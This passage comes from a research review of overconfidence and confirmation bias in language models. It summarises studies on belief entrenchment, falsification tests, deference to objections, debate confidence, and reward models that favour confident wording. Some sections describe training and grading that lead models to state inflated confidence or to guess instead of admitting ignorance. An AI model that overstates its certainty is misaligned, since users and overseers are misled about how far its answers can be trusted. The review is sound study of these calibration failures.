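| Final belief, model D | 30% | 30% | 50% | 90% | 0 |

For model C, the changes are −10, −5, +5 and +10 points, and the first beliefs lie −30, −10, +10 and +30 points from their average. The products of each change and its distance add up to 700, and the squared distances add up to 2,000, so the slope is 700/2,000 = 0.35. Model D's beliefs change by 10 points every time, but its first beliefs don't predict the direction of the change.

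Some violations of the martingale property don't affect the slope. A model that raised every belief by 10 points would score zero, because a uniform shift changes only the intercept, $\beta_0$. A positive slope also doesn't guarantee that beliefs move away from 50%. If the line crosses zero at 30%, a first belief of 40% will tend to rise toward 50%, against the model's initial leaning. The test also assumes that the first beliefs were calibrated, which also matters for methods that remove bias.

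He and colleagues tested six post-trained models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. The questions came from three places:

- forecasting questions on the sites Metaculus and Polymarket
- opinions posted on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite counterarguments
- papers submitted to the machine learning conference ICLR, where the model had to decide on acceptance after reading the abstract and the reviews.

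The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. They received no special prompt, a prompt to think critically, or a prompt to hold on to their initial view. GPT-4o scored the belief expressed in each step from 0 to 1.

With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and domain had a positive slope, and 48 of these were statistically significant. The table gives the average over the six models.

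| Domain | No special prompt | Think critically | Hold on to initial view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.031 | 0.018 | 0.062 |
| r/ChangeMyView | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.112 |
| Paper decisions | 0.086 | 0.087 | −0.002 |

These slopes apply to each reasoning step, so their effects can compound. If the line crosses zero at 50%, a slope of 0.1 multiplies a belief's distance from 50% by 1.1 at each step. Five steps would then move a belief from 60% to 66%. With the forecasting average of 0.037, five steps would move it only to 62%.

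The prompt to hold on to the initial view should have produced the largest slopes in every domain, but on paper decisions it produced the only three negative slopes, down to −0.149 for DeepSeek V3. Models given this instruction may state their initial view so strongly that it can only soften. Whatever the reason, the score didn't detect a bias that the researchers had deliberately prompted. He and colleagues report an average slope of 0.086 for this domain, but the slopes in their table average 0.057 unless we ignore the minus signs, which gives 0.086.

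With debate, 12 of the 18 forecasting slopes were negative and none was significant. All 18 slopes for paper decisions were positive, averaging 0.14. Arguing both sides may therefore help in some domains, but it doesn't reliably prevent entrenchment.

The slope can also be positive when the model's confidence never changes. Suppose a model is 80% sure of one claim and 20% sure of another throughout, but its opening sentences are so noncommittal that a reader scores them at 60% and 40%. As the text becomes more explicit, the scores move to 80% and 20%, and the slope is 2. A slope of 0.1 would require the first scores to be only about 9% too close to the middle. He et al. checked GPT-4o's scores against those of two people and three other models, and found correlations of 0.72 to 0.88. But this agreement doesn't rule out the problem, because other readers of the same noncommittal sentences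 would make the same mistake.

In forecasting, setups with larger slopes, positive or negative, had worse Brier scores. For step-by-step reasoning, the fitted line puts the Brier score just below 0.25 at a slope of zero and above 0.25 at a slope of 0.04. Always answering 50% scores exactly 0.25, so mild entrenchment went along with forecasts worse than that. We would expect this if beliefs move away from the base rate without new information, as forecaster B's did. He et al. describe the link as causal, but it is a correlation between setups, and a model that reasons badly could both entrench its beliefs and forecast poorly. The correlation held after they controlled for model, prompt, domain and style of reasoning. They note that they couldn't demonstrate it for paper decisions, where the outcomes are noisy.

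### Repeated answers to one question

If a model becomes entrenched by reading its own answers, its probabilities should change as those answers accumulate. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this on two post-trained models, Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B, by asking each for a long series of answers to the same multiple-choice question. After each answer, they recorded the model's probability of choosing each option next. The martingale property requires these probabilities to stay the same on average.

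On a commonsense question, Llama's average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. The drift mostly disappeared when the prompt contained five answers that the model had given in separate, ordinary runs. Training the model further to make its early probabilities match its later ones also reduced the drift.

The drift may have more to do with the strange request than with belief. Without the five earlier answers, Llama's accuracy on three tests was 46%, 63% and 50%, compared with 61%, 81% and 78% when it answered normally. With the earlier answers, accuracy returned to normal, but calibration didn't consistently improve. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.246 to 0.128 on one test, stayed at about 0.125 on another and rose from 0.107 to 0.197 on the third.

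A stable average also doesn't rule out that a model reinforces its own answers. Suppose an urn starts with one red and one blue ball, and we repeatedly draw a ball at random and return it with another of the same color. If the first draw is red, the chance of red rises to 2/3, and its expected value stays there on later draws. Averaged over all possible draws, the chance of red is always 50%. The process satisfies the martingale property, although each draw makes its own color more likely. A model that behaved like the urn would pass the test while growing more confident in whichever answer it wrote first. To detect that, we would have to group the runs by their first answer and compare the model's later confidence with how often that answer is right.

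### Choosing which evidence to look for

Confirmation bias can also affect which evidence a model collects. Peter Wason studied this in people in 1960. He told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 follow a hidden rule and asked them to find it by proposing other triples. The rule was any three increasing numbers. Someone who suspects "even numbers rising by two" and tests 8, 10, 12 will hear "yes" without learning whether the guess is too narrow. Testing 1, 2, 3 would also get a "yes" and refute the guess. Of 29 participants, only 6 got the rule right on their first announcement. Those 6 proposed 1.79 triples that contradicted their current guess for each one that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for the others.

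Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues ran a version of this game on eleven post-trained models in *Failing to Falsify* (2026), counting three sizes of Qwen3 twice, with and without reasoning. Each model played 80 games of up to 45 turns. On each turn it stated its current guess at the hidden rule, proposed a triple and was told whether the triple fitted the rule. All eleven proposed more triples that fitted their guess than triples that contradicted it, and the ratio of contradicting to fitting triples ranged from 0.14 to 0.72.

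The researchers then tried two prompts that psychologists had developed for people. Under the first, the model must pick a property of the previous triple and construct a triple with the opposite property. Under the second, it must find two rules at once, the hidden rule and its complement, so that a triple outside the hidden rule counts as an example of the complement rather than just a "no". The table gives averages over the models in each group.

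| | Success, no special prompt | Success, opposites | Success, two rules | Ratio, no special prompt | Ratio, opposites | Ratio, two rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six models with reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Five models without reasoning | 19% | 25% | 13% | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Jhaveri and colleagues report that the prompts raised the discovery rate from 42% to 56% on average. Those figures match the averages for the six models with reasoning across both prompts. The other five models started near 19%, and the prompt asking for two rules lowered their rate slightly.

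Within each group, models that tested more contradicting triples found the rule more often. But when the same Qwen3 models were run with and without reasoning, reasoning raised success at every size. For the largest model, success rose from 33% to 41% while the ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. A model can therefore get better at the game while testing its guesses less critically, so confirmation bias is at most one of several causes of failure.

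Proposing triples that fit a guess isn't always a mistake. Jhaveri and colleagues cite an argument by Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha that such triples can refute the guess when the true rule is narrower. If the guess is "increasing numbers" and the rule is "increasing even numbers", the triple 1, 2, 3 fits the guess but gets a "no". Jhaveri and colleagues kept Wason's measure because their hidden rules are generally broad.

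They also trained Qwen3 models on the triples these models had proposed when prompted to think in opposites. The trained models found more rules without the prompt and did better on a different task, working out which objects activate a machine. They were also better at correcting wrong answers to competition math problems. With up to five retries, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 60% of one set, up from 33% before training, but the gains for the 32-billion-parameter model were too small to distinguish from chance. Training can therefore change the habit fairly easily, but this doesn't show whether the habit came from human text or from post-training. The study also didn't measure the models' confidence in their guesses, and a model might choose uninformative tests but still have low confidence in its guess.

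### Seeing its own answer and hearing an objection

Researchers can get an answer from a language model and then ask again with every trace of that answer removed, which is impossible with people. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, used this method to separate a model's tendency to keep its answer from its response to advice. They ran most of their tests on Gemma 3 12B.

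The model first chose between two possible latitudes for a city. It then received advice, supposedly from another model with a known accuracy between 50% and 100%, and made a final choice. The other model didn't exist, so the researchers could make the advice agree with the first answer, oppose it or contain no answer. In half the conditions the model could see its first answer, and in the other half they replaced it with "xx". They measured confidence using the answer probabilities, which they rescaled so that first answers were well calibrated.

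The model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. With the answer visible and no advice, it never changed its answer. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias. They also compared the model's final confidence in its first answer with the confidence that Bayes' theorem implies, given the model's initial confidence and the accuracy of the advice. Positive numbers in the table indicate overconfidence.

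| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.210 |
| Agrees | 0.051 | 0.090 |
| Opposes | −0.300 | 0.086 |

Showing the model its own answer made it overconfident by 21 points. In a separate test with numbers that were obviously odd or even, the researchers replaced the visible answer with a wrong one. The model corrected it 74.5% of the time, so it wasn't just copying the answer it was shown, but it still kept the wrong answer in about a quarter of cases.

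When its first answer was hidden, the model overreacted to opposing advice, which is the reverse of confirmation bias. It lowered its confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have after opposing advice, but raised it only 1.1 times as much as it should have after agreeing advice. If the model starts out 80% sure and advice with 70% accuracy disagrees, the odds should fall from 4 to 1.71, which is a confidence of 63%. A drop 2.58 times as large takes confidence to 37%, so the model switches to the other answer. When its initial confidence was below 77%, it usually switched even after advice that the prompt described as no better than chance.

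Giving more weight to opposing evidence is the opposite of confirmation bias as defined above. When the first answer was visible, opposing advice still counted for twice as much as it should have, after the researchers subtracted the boost from seeing that answer. In the table, the two errors nearly cancel, so neither is visible in the final overconfidence of 9 points. Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o showed the same combination, so one model can both stick to its answer and give in to criticism.

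Other studies also find errors in updating that have no clear connection to a first answer. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, showed seven post-trained models 100 flips of a biased coin, one at a time. After each flip, they compared the model's probability of heads with the Bayesian estimate, which after $h$ heads in $t$ flips is

$$\frac{1+h}{2+t}.$$

Smaller models stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often moved too far toward 0 or 100%. The larger models look overconfident, but they were exaggerating real evidence. The prompt asked them to predict the next flip, so they may also have been naming the more likely side, as GPT-4o may have done with the marbles.

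Two further studies suggest that models update their beliefs too weakly. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), models trying to identify the correct hypothesis from experiments ended up giving it a probability over 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian experimenter did. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models' belief changes became smaller and less Bayesian as games went on. This could happen because models entrench their early beliefs or because they lose track of a long history.

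### The same answer from two speakers

The boost from seeing an answer might come from the answer's presence in the conversation or from who gave it. To separate the two, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented identical answers either as the assistant's own message or as part of the user's message. They used the post-trained versions of their six models and asked about each MMLU question's four options in turn. The answer attributed to the model was therefore often one it wouldn't have chosen, and was wrong three times out of four.

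Models were more confident in an answer when it was presented as the assistant's own. The increase was 15.8 points when confidence was measured with P(True), 18.1 with stated percentages and 26.8 with verbal phrases. It varied a lot between models: with stated percentages, it was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35.4 for Qwen3 30B. The effect also appeared in math problems, questions about common misconceptions and questions without listed options. GPT-5.2 showed it too, with confidence on MMLU rising by 8 to 22 points.

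Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias. They suggest that a model expresses confidence in an answer because it would have written a different one if it weren't confident. That inference would be reasonable if the model had produced the answer, but the researchers had supplied it. The prompts for percentages also asked the model to rate "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other, a small difference that may matter.

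Ownership explains only part of the overconfidence, because these models rated too many answers as probably correct even when the user had given them. Confidence in the four options should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the total was between 198% and 315% for the assistant's answers and between 135% and 243% for the user's.

This result can also be consistent with Gemma's deference to advice, even though the models here gave less weight to the other speaker, because the two studies used different tasks. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about one answer with nothing to contradict it, whereas Kumaran and colleagues measured what happens when a second answer conflicts with the first. A model can favor its own answer and still overreact when someone objects.

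### Rising confidence in debates

In a debate that one side must win, the two sides' chances add up to 100%, so we can detect overconfidence without knowing who won. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) arranged 60 debates on policy questions among ten post-trained models. Each model gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech, and privately stated its chance of winning after each speech. They then ran three more sets of 60 debates in which each model faced a copy of itself. The table shows the average stated chance of winning in the original debates and two of these sets.

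| Opponent | After opening | After rebuttal | After closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% |
| A copy of itself | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% |
| A copy of itself, told the odds are 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% |

An individual debater may have good reason to become more confident, but the average over both sides should stay at 50%. In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides ended with at least 75% confidence that they would win. Confidence rose even though the models had received counterarguments, as expected under confirmation bias.

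The Martingale Score could miss this pattern, because a rise of 10 points at every starting level of confidence leaves the slope at zero. This may be one reason He and colleagues found no significant entrenchment in debates about forecasts. Another may be that their models were judging whether an event would happen, not whether they would win the debate.

However, about two thirds of the excess confidence in debates between different models was present after the opening speeches, before either side had read anything from its opponent. Prasad and Nguyen also assigned the sides, so the models weren't defending conclusions they had reached themselves. The models may have been writing as debaters, who rarely predict their own defeat. The timing also favored high confidence, because each model stated its chances after its own latest speech and before reading its opponent's. A careful debater would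 allow for the missing reply, but a model that judged only the text it had seen would always have one more speech from its own side than from the other.

### What this leaves unexplained in base models

The experiments most relevant to confirmation bias all used post-trained models. They can't show whether the bias was already present after pretraining, so they don't yet explain overconfidence in base models.

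The hypothesis doesn't apply in its usual form when researchers read a model's confidence from the probability of an answer letter, because the model hasn't yet written an answer to confirm. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured confidence this way when they found that post-training raised the ECE on MMLU. That increase must have another cause, unless the bias operates inside the computation of a single token, where none of these tests would detect it. Confirmation bias is a more plausible cause when a model reasons at length, rates an already written answer, or decides what to investigate next.

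A direct test would give the same task to a base model and its post-trained versions, ideally including one trained only on example responses. The three Mistral 7B versions that Nakkiran and colleagues compared would be suitable. The text would pose a question with two plausible answers, then give one of them, chosen at random. The answer would come from the writer of the text in some versions and from another person in others, and a control version would give no answer. Researchers would then add one argument for each side, with equal and known likelihood ratios, and vary their order. To suit the base model, the text should read like an ordinary document and follow a few completed examples.

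A base model that becomes more confident in an answer merely because the answer appears in the text is conditioning on that text. An answer in human writing is usually evidence, so to show that the increase is unjustified, the document would have to state that the answer was picked at random. Confirmation bias in the strict sense would appear as a larger $w$ for arguments that support the given answer, and changing the answer would have to shift the larger $w$ to arguments for the new one. If the model is imitating one-sided argument, the effect should be stronger in an opinion essay than in an encyclopedia entry. If none of these effects appears in the base model but all of them appear after post-training, the bias comes from post-training.

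## Overconfidence added by training after pretraining

Most people only use post-trained models, so much of the overconfidence they see may come from training after pretraining. Post-trained models have higher calibration error than pretrained models on most tests, which is consistent with this. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives a general reason for the higher error: training improves what developers measure, and they rarely measure calibration.

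The change is clearest in errors made with near certainty. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five base models and their post-trained versions 22,267 factual questions and counted the wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. The post-trained versions gave 10 to 35 times as many of these as the base models. In a separate test of three pairs, the post-trained models received the same bare prompts as the base models and still gave 4 to 14 times as many, so the chat format explains only part of the increase.

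The direction of this result is more reliable than its size, because the paper's counts for the same models differ between tables. Qwen3 8B goes from 50 such errors to 1,768 in one table and from 92 to 924 in another. Huang, Li and colleagues also followed a Llama 3.1 8B model through the stages of post-training. They conclude that training on example responses narrows the model's distribution, and training on preferences then widens the gap between the top answer and the alternatives.

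### Reward models that favor high confidence

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. They then train the language model to get high scores from the reward model. If the reward model gives higher scores to confident responses regardless of quality, the language model will learn to sound confident.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* on about 3,000 pairs of responses, with one response in each pair marked as better. They added a line with a random confidence score to each response, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). The table shows how often each model preferred the better response without scores, and what it preferred with them. Tulu 2 is a language model trained on preferences, whose probabilities can serve as reward scores.

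| Model | Better response, no scores | High score on the better response | High score on the worse response | Worse response with high score over better one with low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM 8B | 92% | 97% | 87% | 59% |
| Llama 3 8B reward model | 83% | 97% | 94% | 52% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 75% | 60% | 59% | 36% |

All three models usually preferred a high score even on the *worse* response, though Tulu's preference was mild. That preference would be reasonable for a good response. For the other two models, swapping the scores made the worse response win more than half the time. A worse response isn't always factually wrong, since the pairs also differ in length and tone, but that doesn't explain why a high score should improve it.

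Leng and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with reinforcement learning, starting from versions already trained on example responses. They measured each model's stated confidence on six sets of questions, with and without reasoning. They report that standard training generally worsened calibration, but the expected calibration error (ECE) rose in 11 of the 24 comparisons and fell in the other 13.

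The ECE may have fallen because the models became more accurate, even if their confidence didn't drop. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its accuracy plus its ECE equals its average confidence. This sum rose in all 24 comparisons, but only by about one percentage point on average, and it was usually already above 90%. Standard reinforcement learning therefore seems to have slightly raised the stated confidence of models that were already very overconfident.

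The effect on Llama was larger when some of the training prompts asked for a confidence score, so the reward model's input included the score. The sum then reached at least 96% on every test. When the model answered without reasoning, its confidence was hardly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers also retrained the reward models to prefer high confidence scores on better responses and low ones on worse responses. With the same prompts, this lowered the ECE in all 24 comparisons. Only the reward model had changed, so this is good evidence that its preferences affect how much confidence a language model states.

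### Preference collapse

Training on preferences can also make a model too certain without any bias towards confident wording. Developers usually add a penalty to stop the model from moving too far from its starting point. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, the training objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

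The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the new model has moved from the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, examine what this objective does when raters disagree. Without the penalty, the best policy is always to give the response with the highest reward. If 51% of raters prefer coffee to tea, that policy is to suggest coffee every time.

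With the penalty, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Reward models usually assume that the difference in reward between two responses is the logarithm of the raters' odds, so

$$\text{new odds} = \text{starting odds} \times (\text{raters' odds})^{1/\beta}.$$

Suppose 60% of raters prefer a response, so the odds in its favor are 1.5. The table shows the final probability of that response for different starting points.

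| Starting probability | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 36% | 94% |
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 80% | 86% | 90% | 99.6% |

The trained model's probabilities match the raters' preferences only if the starting model gives the responses equal probability and $\beta$ is 1. A smaller $\beta$ exaggerates the raters' preferences, and a larger one keeps the result closer to the starting model. Even at $\beta = 1$, the starting model's preference can outweigh the raters'. For example, a response that starts at 99% ends at 92% if only 10% of raters prefer it.

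Xiao, Li and colleagues use the term *preference collapse* for the extreme case where the model practically ignores minority preferences. They found that Llama 2 7B and OPT 1.3B often started with nearly all their probability on one of two responses. They suspect that response length is partly responsible, because each additional token lowers a response's probability.

These results are about preferences between responses, not facts, but the same formula could make a calibrated model overconfident. Suppose a model assigns 70% probability to an answer, and such answers are right 70% of the time. Suppose also that 70% of raters favor the answer, for the same reasons that the writers of the training text did. At $\beta = 1$, training raises the model's probability to 84% because it counts the same evidence twice. If the raters had independent knowledge, some of that increase would be justified.

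Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains on the pairs themselves. Its loss for a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$ is

$$-\log \sigma\bigl(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\bigr), \qquad r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If 100 raters judged the same pair and 60 chose the first response, the total loss would be lowest at a gap in reward that matches 60%. But if the pair has only one rating, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Huang, Li and colleagues argue that this drives probabilities to extremes even when the model has no knowledge to support its answer.

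Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, argue that preference collapse carries over to multiple-choice questions, where a model puts nearly all its probability on one letter. They found an ECE of 0.14 to 0.20 in four models trained on preferences. But they chose these models for their poor calibration, and the official Llama 3.1 8B did reasonably well in their tests. Their results therefore don't show how common the problem is, or that preference collapse causes it.

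### Rewarding only correct answers

For mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, developers can skip the raters and reward a response only if its final answer is correct. Suppose A is the right answer to 70% of a group of questions that the model can't tell apart, and B is right for the rest. If the model answers A with probability $p$, its expected reward is

$$0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p.$$

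This is highest at $p = 1$, while log loss is lowest at $p = 0.7$. Rewarding correctness therefore pushes the model to answer A every time, even when A is only slightly more likely to be correct.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that such rewards make overconfidence unavoidable. They claim that, without a term that encourages variety, the best policy puts all its probability on a single correct response. This is too strong, because if several responses are correct, any mixture of them earns the same reward. But the reward still gives the model no reason to keep any probability on answers it considers less likely.

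They then trained Qwen3 8B on math problems and tested it on a 2024 competition. Accuracy improved, but average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The part of the ECE from overconfident bins rose from 0.312 to 0.362, so confidence grew faster than accuracy. The description of this experiment doesn't include how they measured confidence.

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, a study from Amazon's AI lab by Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained each model on 500 questions from CommonsenseQA or 500 examples from OpenAI's moderation data, where the task is to label a prompt safe or unsafe. They then tested it on held-out data from the same source and on a similar dataset it hadn't trained on. They measured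 confidence as the probability of the token that gives the final decision. The table shows averages over the three models.

| Test | Accuracy: start | Accuracy: fine-tuned | Accuracy: RL | ECE: start | ECE: fine-tuned | ECE: RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 75% | 76% | 80% | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| OpenBookQA (new data) | 86% | 87% | 91% | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| OpenAI moderation | 79% | 86% | 89% | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
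| XSTest (new data) | 80% | 83% | 85% | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

Reinforcement learning gave the highest accuracy, but supervised fine-tuning gave much better calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) similarly reports that Qwen3 4B was well calibrated after supervised fine-tuning, but that reinforcement learning and DPO made its calibration worse.

The Amazon study doesn't show that reinforcement learning created the overconfidence. The starting models already had confidence near 100%, and their ECE fell slightly during reinforcement learning because accuracy improved. Yaldiz and colleagues call these "base" models, but the names match Qwen's post-trained releases. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because the fine-tuned models answered directly while the others reasoned first.

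Reasoning matters here because the decision comes at the end of it. Yaldiz and colleagues drew 64 responses to each question from the starting models. In 95% to nearly 100% of the responses, the decision token had a probability above 99%, whether or not the decision was right. Reinforcement learning can only favor responses that the model produces, and these models produced almost none with moderate confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a similar obstacle for stated confidence, where the figures models give cluster so tightly that training rarely explores others.

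The researchers then replaced a model's reasoning on one question with its reasoning from another question, where it had reached a different label. The model switched to the new label 92% to 100% of the time, again with a probability close to 100%. They conclude that the decision token merely extracts the conclusion of the reasoning, even if the reasoning is wrong, and carries no information about the model's uncertainty.

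The uncertainty may still show up elsewhere, such as in whether repeated attempts reach the same conclusion. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) found that models trained with reinforcement learning had poorly calibrated confidence before they reasoned. But their confidence in the completed reasoning was better at identifying reliable answers than that of models given the two other kinds of training tested.

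Overconfidence could reinforce itself when developers have no answer key and base the reward on the model's own answers. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* describes how a confidently wrong model can reward its own mistake and become more likely to repeat it. With an answer key, the same mistake gets no reward. But even a perfect answer key can only be used to check the answer, not the model's confidence in it, and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) argues that developers have to train for calibration separately.

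### When "I don't know" earns nothing

The way developers grade models also affects whether a model admits that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests give one point for a right answer and zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right then earns $p$ points on average, so guessing scores higher than "I don't know" whenever $p$ is above zero. For example, a model that guesses someone's birthday at random earns an average of 1/365 of a point, while "I don't know" earns zero.

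If a wrong answer costs $k$ points, the expected score for answering is $p - k(1-p)$. Setting this to zero gives the break-even point:

$$p = \frac{k}{1+k}.$$

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each error. With a penalty of 1 point, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 and to 90% with a penalty of 9. (They list a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.) Ghosh and colleagues deducted 2 points per error in their test, so the models should have declined to answer whenever their chance of being right was below 67%.

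Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores responses from 1 to 10 and may give "I don't know" partial credit, but that answer could still score lower than one with invented facts.

This argument explains why models guess, but a guess isn't overconfident if the model adds that it is probably wrong. The guess becomes misleading when the format doesn't let the model express doubt, or when the grader marks down answers that express it. Kalai and colleagues support their argument with theory and the survey of benchmarks. They don't test it by training models under different grading rules.

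### What token probabilities mean after post-training

The calibration diagrams in OpenAI's GPT-4 report are the best-known evidence that post-training causes overconfidence, but some readers online dispute this interpretation. Suppose a model has good reason to think that A is 80% likely to be right and B 20%. A base model may answer B one time in five, but a helpful assistant should answer A every time, just as GPT-4o may have named the more likely marble. The assistant's token confidence in A would then be 100%, and a reliability diagram would show it as overconfident, even if it could still tell a user that A is only 80% likely.

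On this view, post-training changes a token probability from an estimate of how the text continues to a reflection of the model's choice of what to write. The reward calculation above supports this, because always giving the more likely answer earns the most reward whether that answer is 70% or 99% likely to be right.

If this were the whole explanation, a post-trained model would always have 100% confidence, and its ECE would equal its error rate. In the MMLU results from Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, both Gemma 3 models had an ECE within about one percentage point of their error rate in chat format. But Llama 3.1 8B was wrong on 30.9% of the questions and had an ECE of 0.167, so its confidence was well below 100%. This comparison assumes that the reported ECE refers to the chosen answer.

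Xiao, Hou and colleagues applied temperature scaling to their four models. This method divides the logarithms of all the probabilities by one constant, then rescales the results so that the probabilities sum to 1. It doesn't change which option ranks highest, but it reduced the models' ECE by 42% to 60% on questions like those they used to choose the constant. A large part of the error was therefore uniform exaggeration, and the probabilities still contained useful information. A program that relies on the unadjusted probabilities would still accept too many wrong answers.

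Sampled confidence doesn't settle the dispute, because a model that always writes the more likely answer will give that answer in every sample. This problem affects Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that DPO harmed the calibration of Mistral 7B, and Huang, Li and colleagues' finding that post-trained models repeated 68% of their near-certain errors when sampled again. P(True) has the same problem, since a model may write "True" whenever it assigns an answer more than a 50% chance of being right.

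A model that always gives its best reply can still write "80%", so stated confidence is a better test. Leng and colleagues' results therefore answer the objection. Their reward models gave higher rewards to high stated confidence, even on worse responses, and training Llama with a reward model whose input included the confidence scores pushed its stated confidence close to the maximum. But the models in those experiments had already been trained on example responses, so the results don't show what confidence base models would have stated.

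Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did include base models. Stated percentages were worse calibrated after post-training, which the objection can't explain. The base models were already poorly calibrated by this measure, however. Most other studies of stated confidence tested only post-trained models. Sun and colleagues, for example, found clear overconfidence but didn't test base versions of their models, so the overconfidence could have come from any stage of training.

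## Whether debiasing methods need a bias to start from

A debiasing method is any procedure meant to remove a systematic error from a model's judgments. Only some of these methods need a bias to work on and are useless or harmful without one. Methods that estimate a bias and subtract it leave an unbiased model unchanged, provided the estimate is accurate. Training on outcomes needs no bias and can improve even a calibrated model. Methods that rely on a better-calibrated reference model, a deliberately biased one, or agreement among the model's own answers can make a calibrated model worse.

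### Fitting a temperature to known answers

Guo and colleagues found temperature scaling to be the simplest remedy for miscalibrated neural networks, and often the most effective. It raises each of a model's probabilities to a power $\beta$ and rescales them:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{\beta}}{\sum_j p_j^{\beta}}.$$

A $\beta$ below 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and a $\beta$ above 1 moves them further apart. The temperature is $1/\beta$, the constant that divides the logarithms of the probabilities. Developers choose $\beta$ by minimizing log loss on a calibration set of questions with known answers. If a model assigns 80% probability to its chosen answer on yes-or-no questions but is right 70% of the time, the best $\beta$ is about 0.61.

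Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that at the best $\beta$, the model's log loss equals the loss expected if its adjusted probabilities were correct. A calibrated model already meets this condition at $\beta = 1$, so with enough questions, temperature scaling leaves it unchanged. Mattei and Loureiro trace the method to the statistician David Cox, who used it in 1958 to test calibration. A fitted $\beta$ below 1 meant that a forecaster's probabilities varied too much, and one above 1 meant too little.

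When the calibration set is small, the fit partly reflects chance. Suppose a model gives every answer 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time in the long run. On 100 questions, its accuracy will typically be about 4 points off, and temperature scaling will move its confidence by the same amount. If the model makes no errors on the calibration set, the loss keeps falling as $\beta$ grows, and the fit pushes confidence to 100%. A calibrated model with 90% accuracy would make no errors on a set of 20 questions 12% of the time. Mattei and Loureiro suggest not letting $\beta$ exceed 1. But then chance errors in the fit can only lower confidence, so a calibrated model would come out slightly underconfident on average.

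A fitted $\beta$ of 1 also doesn't guarantee calibration, because overconfidence on some questions can cancel underconfidence on others. Lowering $\beta$ moves probabilities toward an even split, not toward the base rate. Forecaster B's 50% and 0% would stay the same at any $\beta$, although both are too far from the base rate of 20%.

### Subtracting the answer to an empty question

Contextual calibration corrects a preference for certain answers. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) showed GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early base models, a few labeled examples and asked for the label of a new one. Reordering four example movie reviews could change a small GPT-3 model's accuracy from 54% to 93%. The models favored labels that were frequent in the examples, labels near the end of the prompt, and words that are common in the training text. In a test with 14 equally frequent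 topics, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

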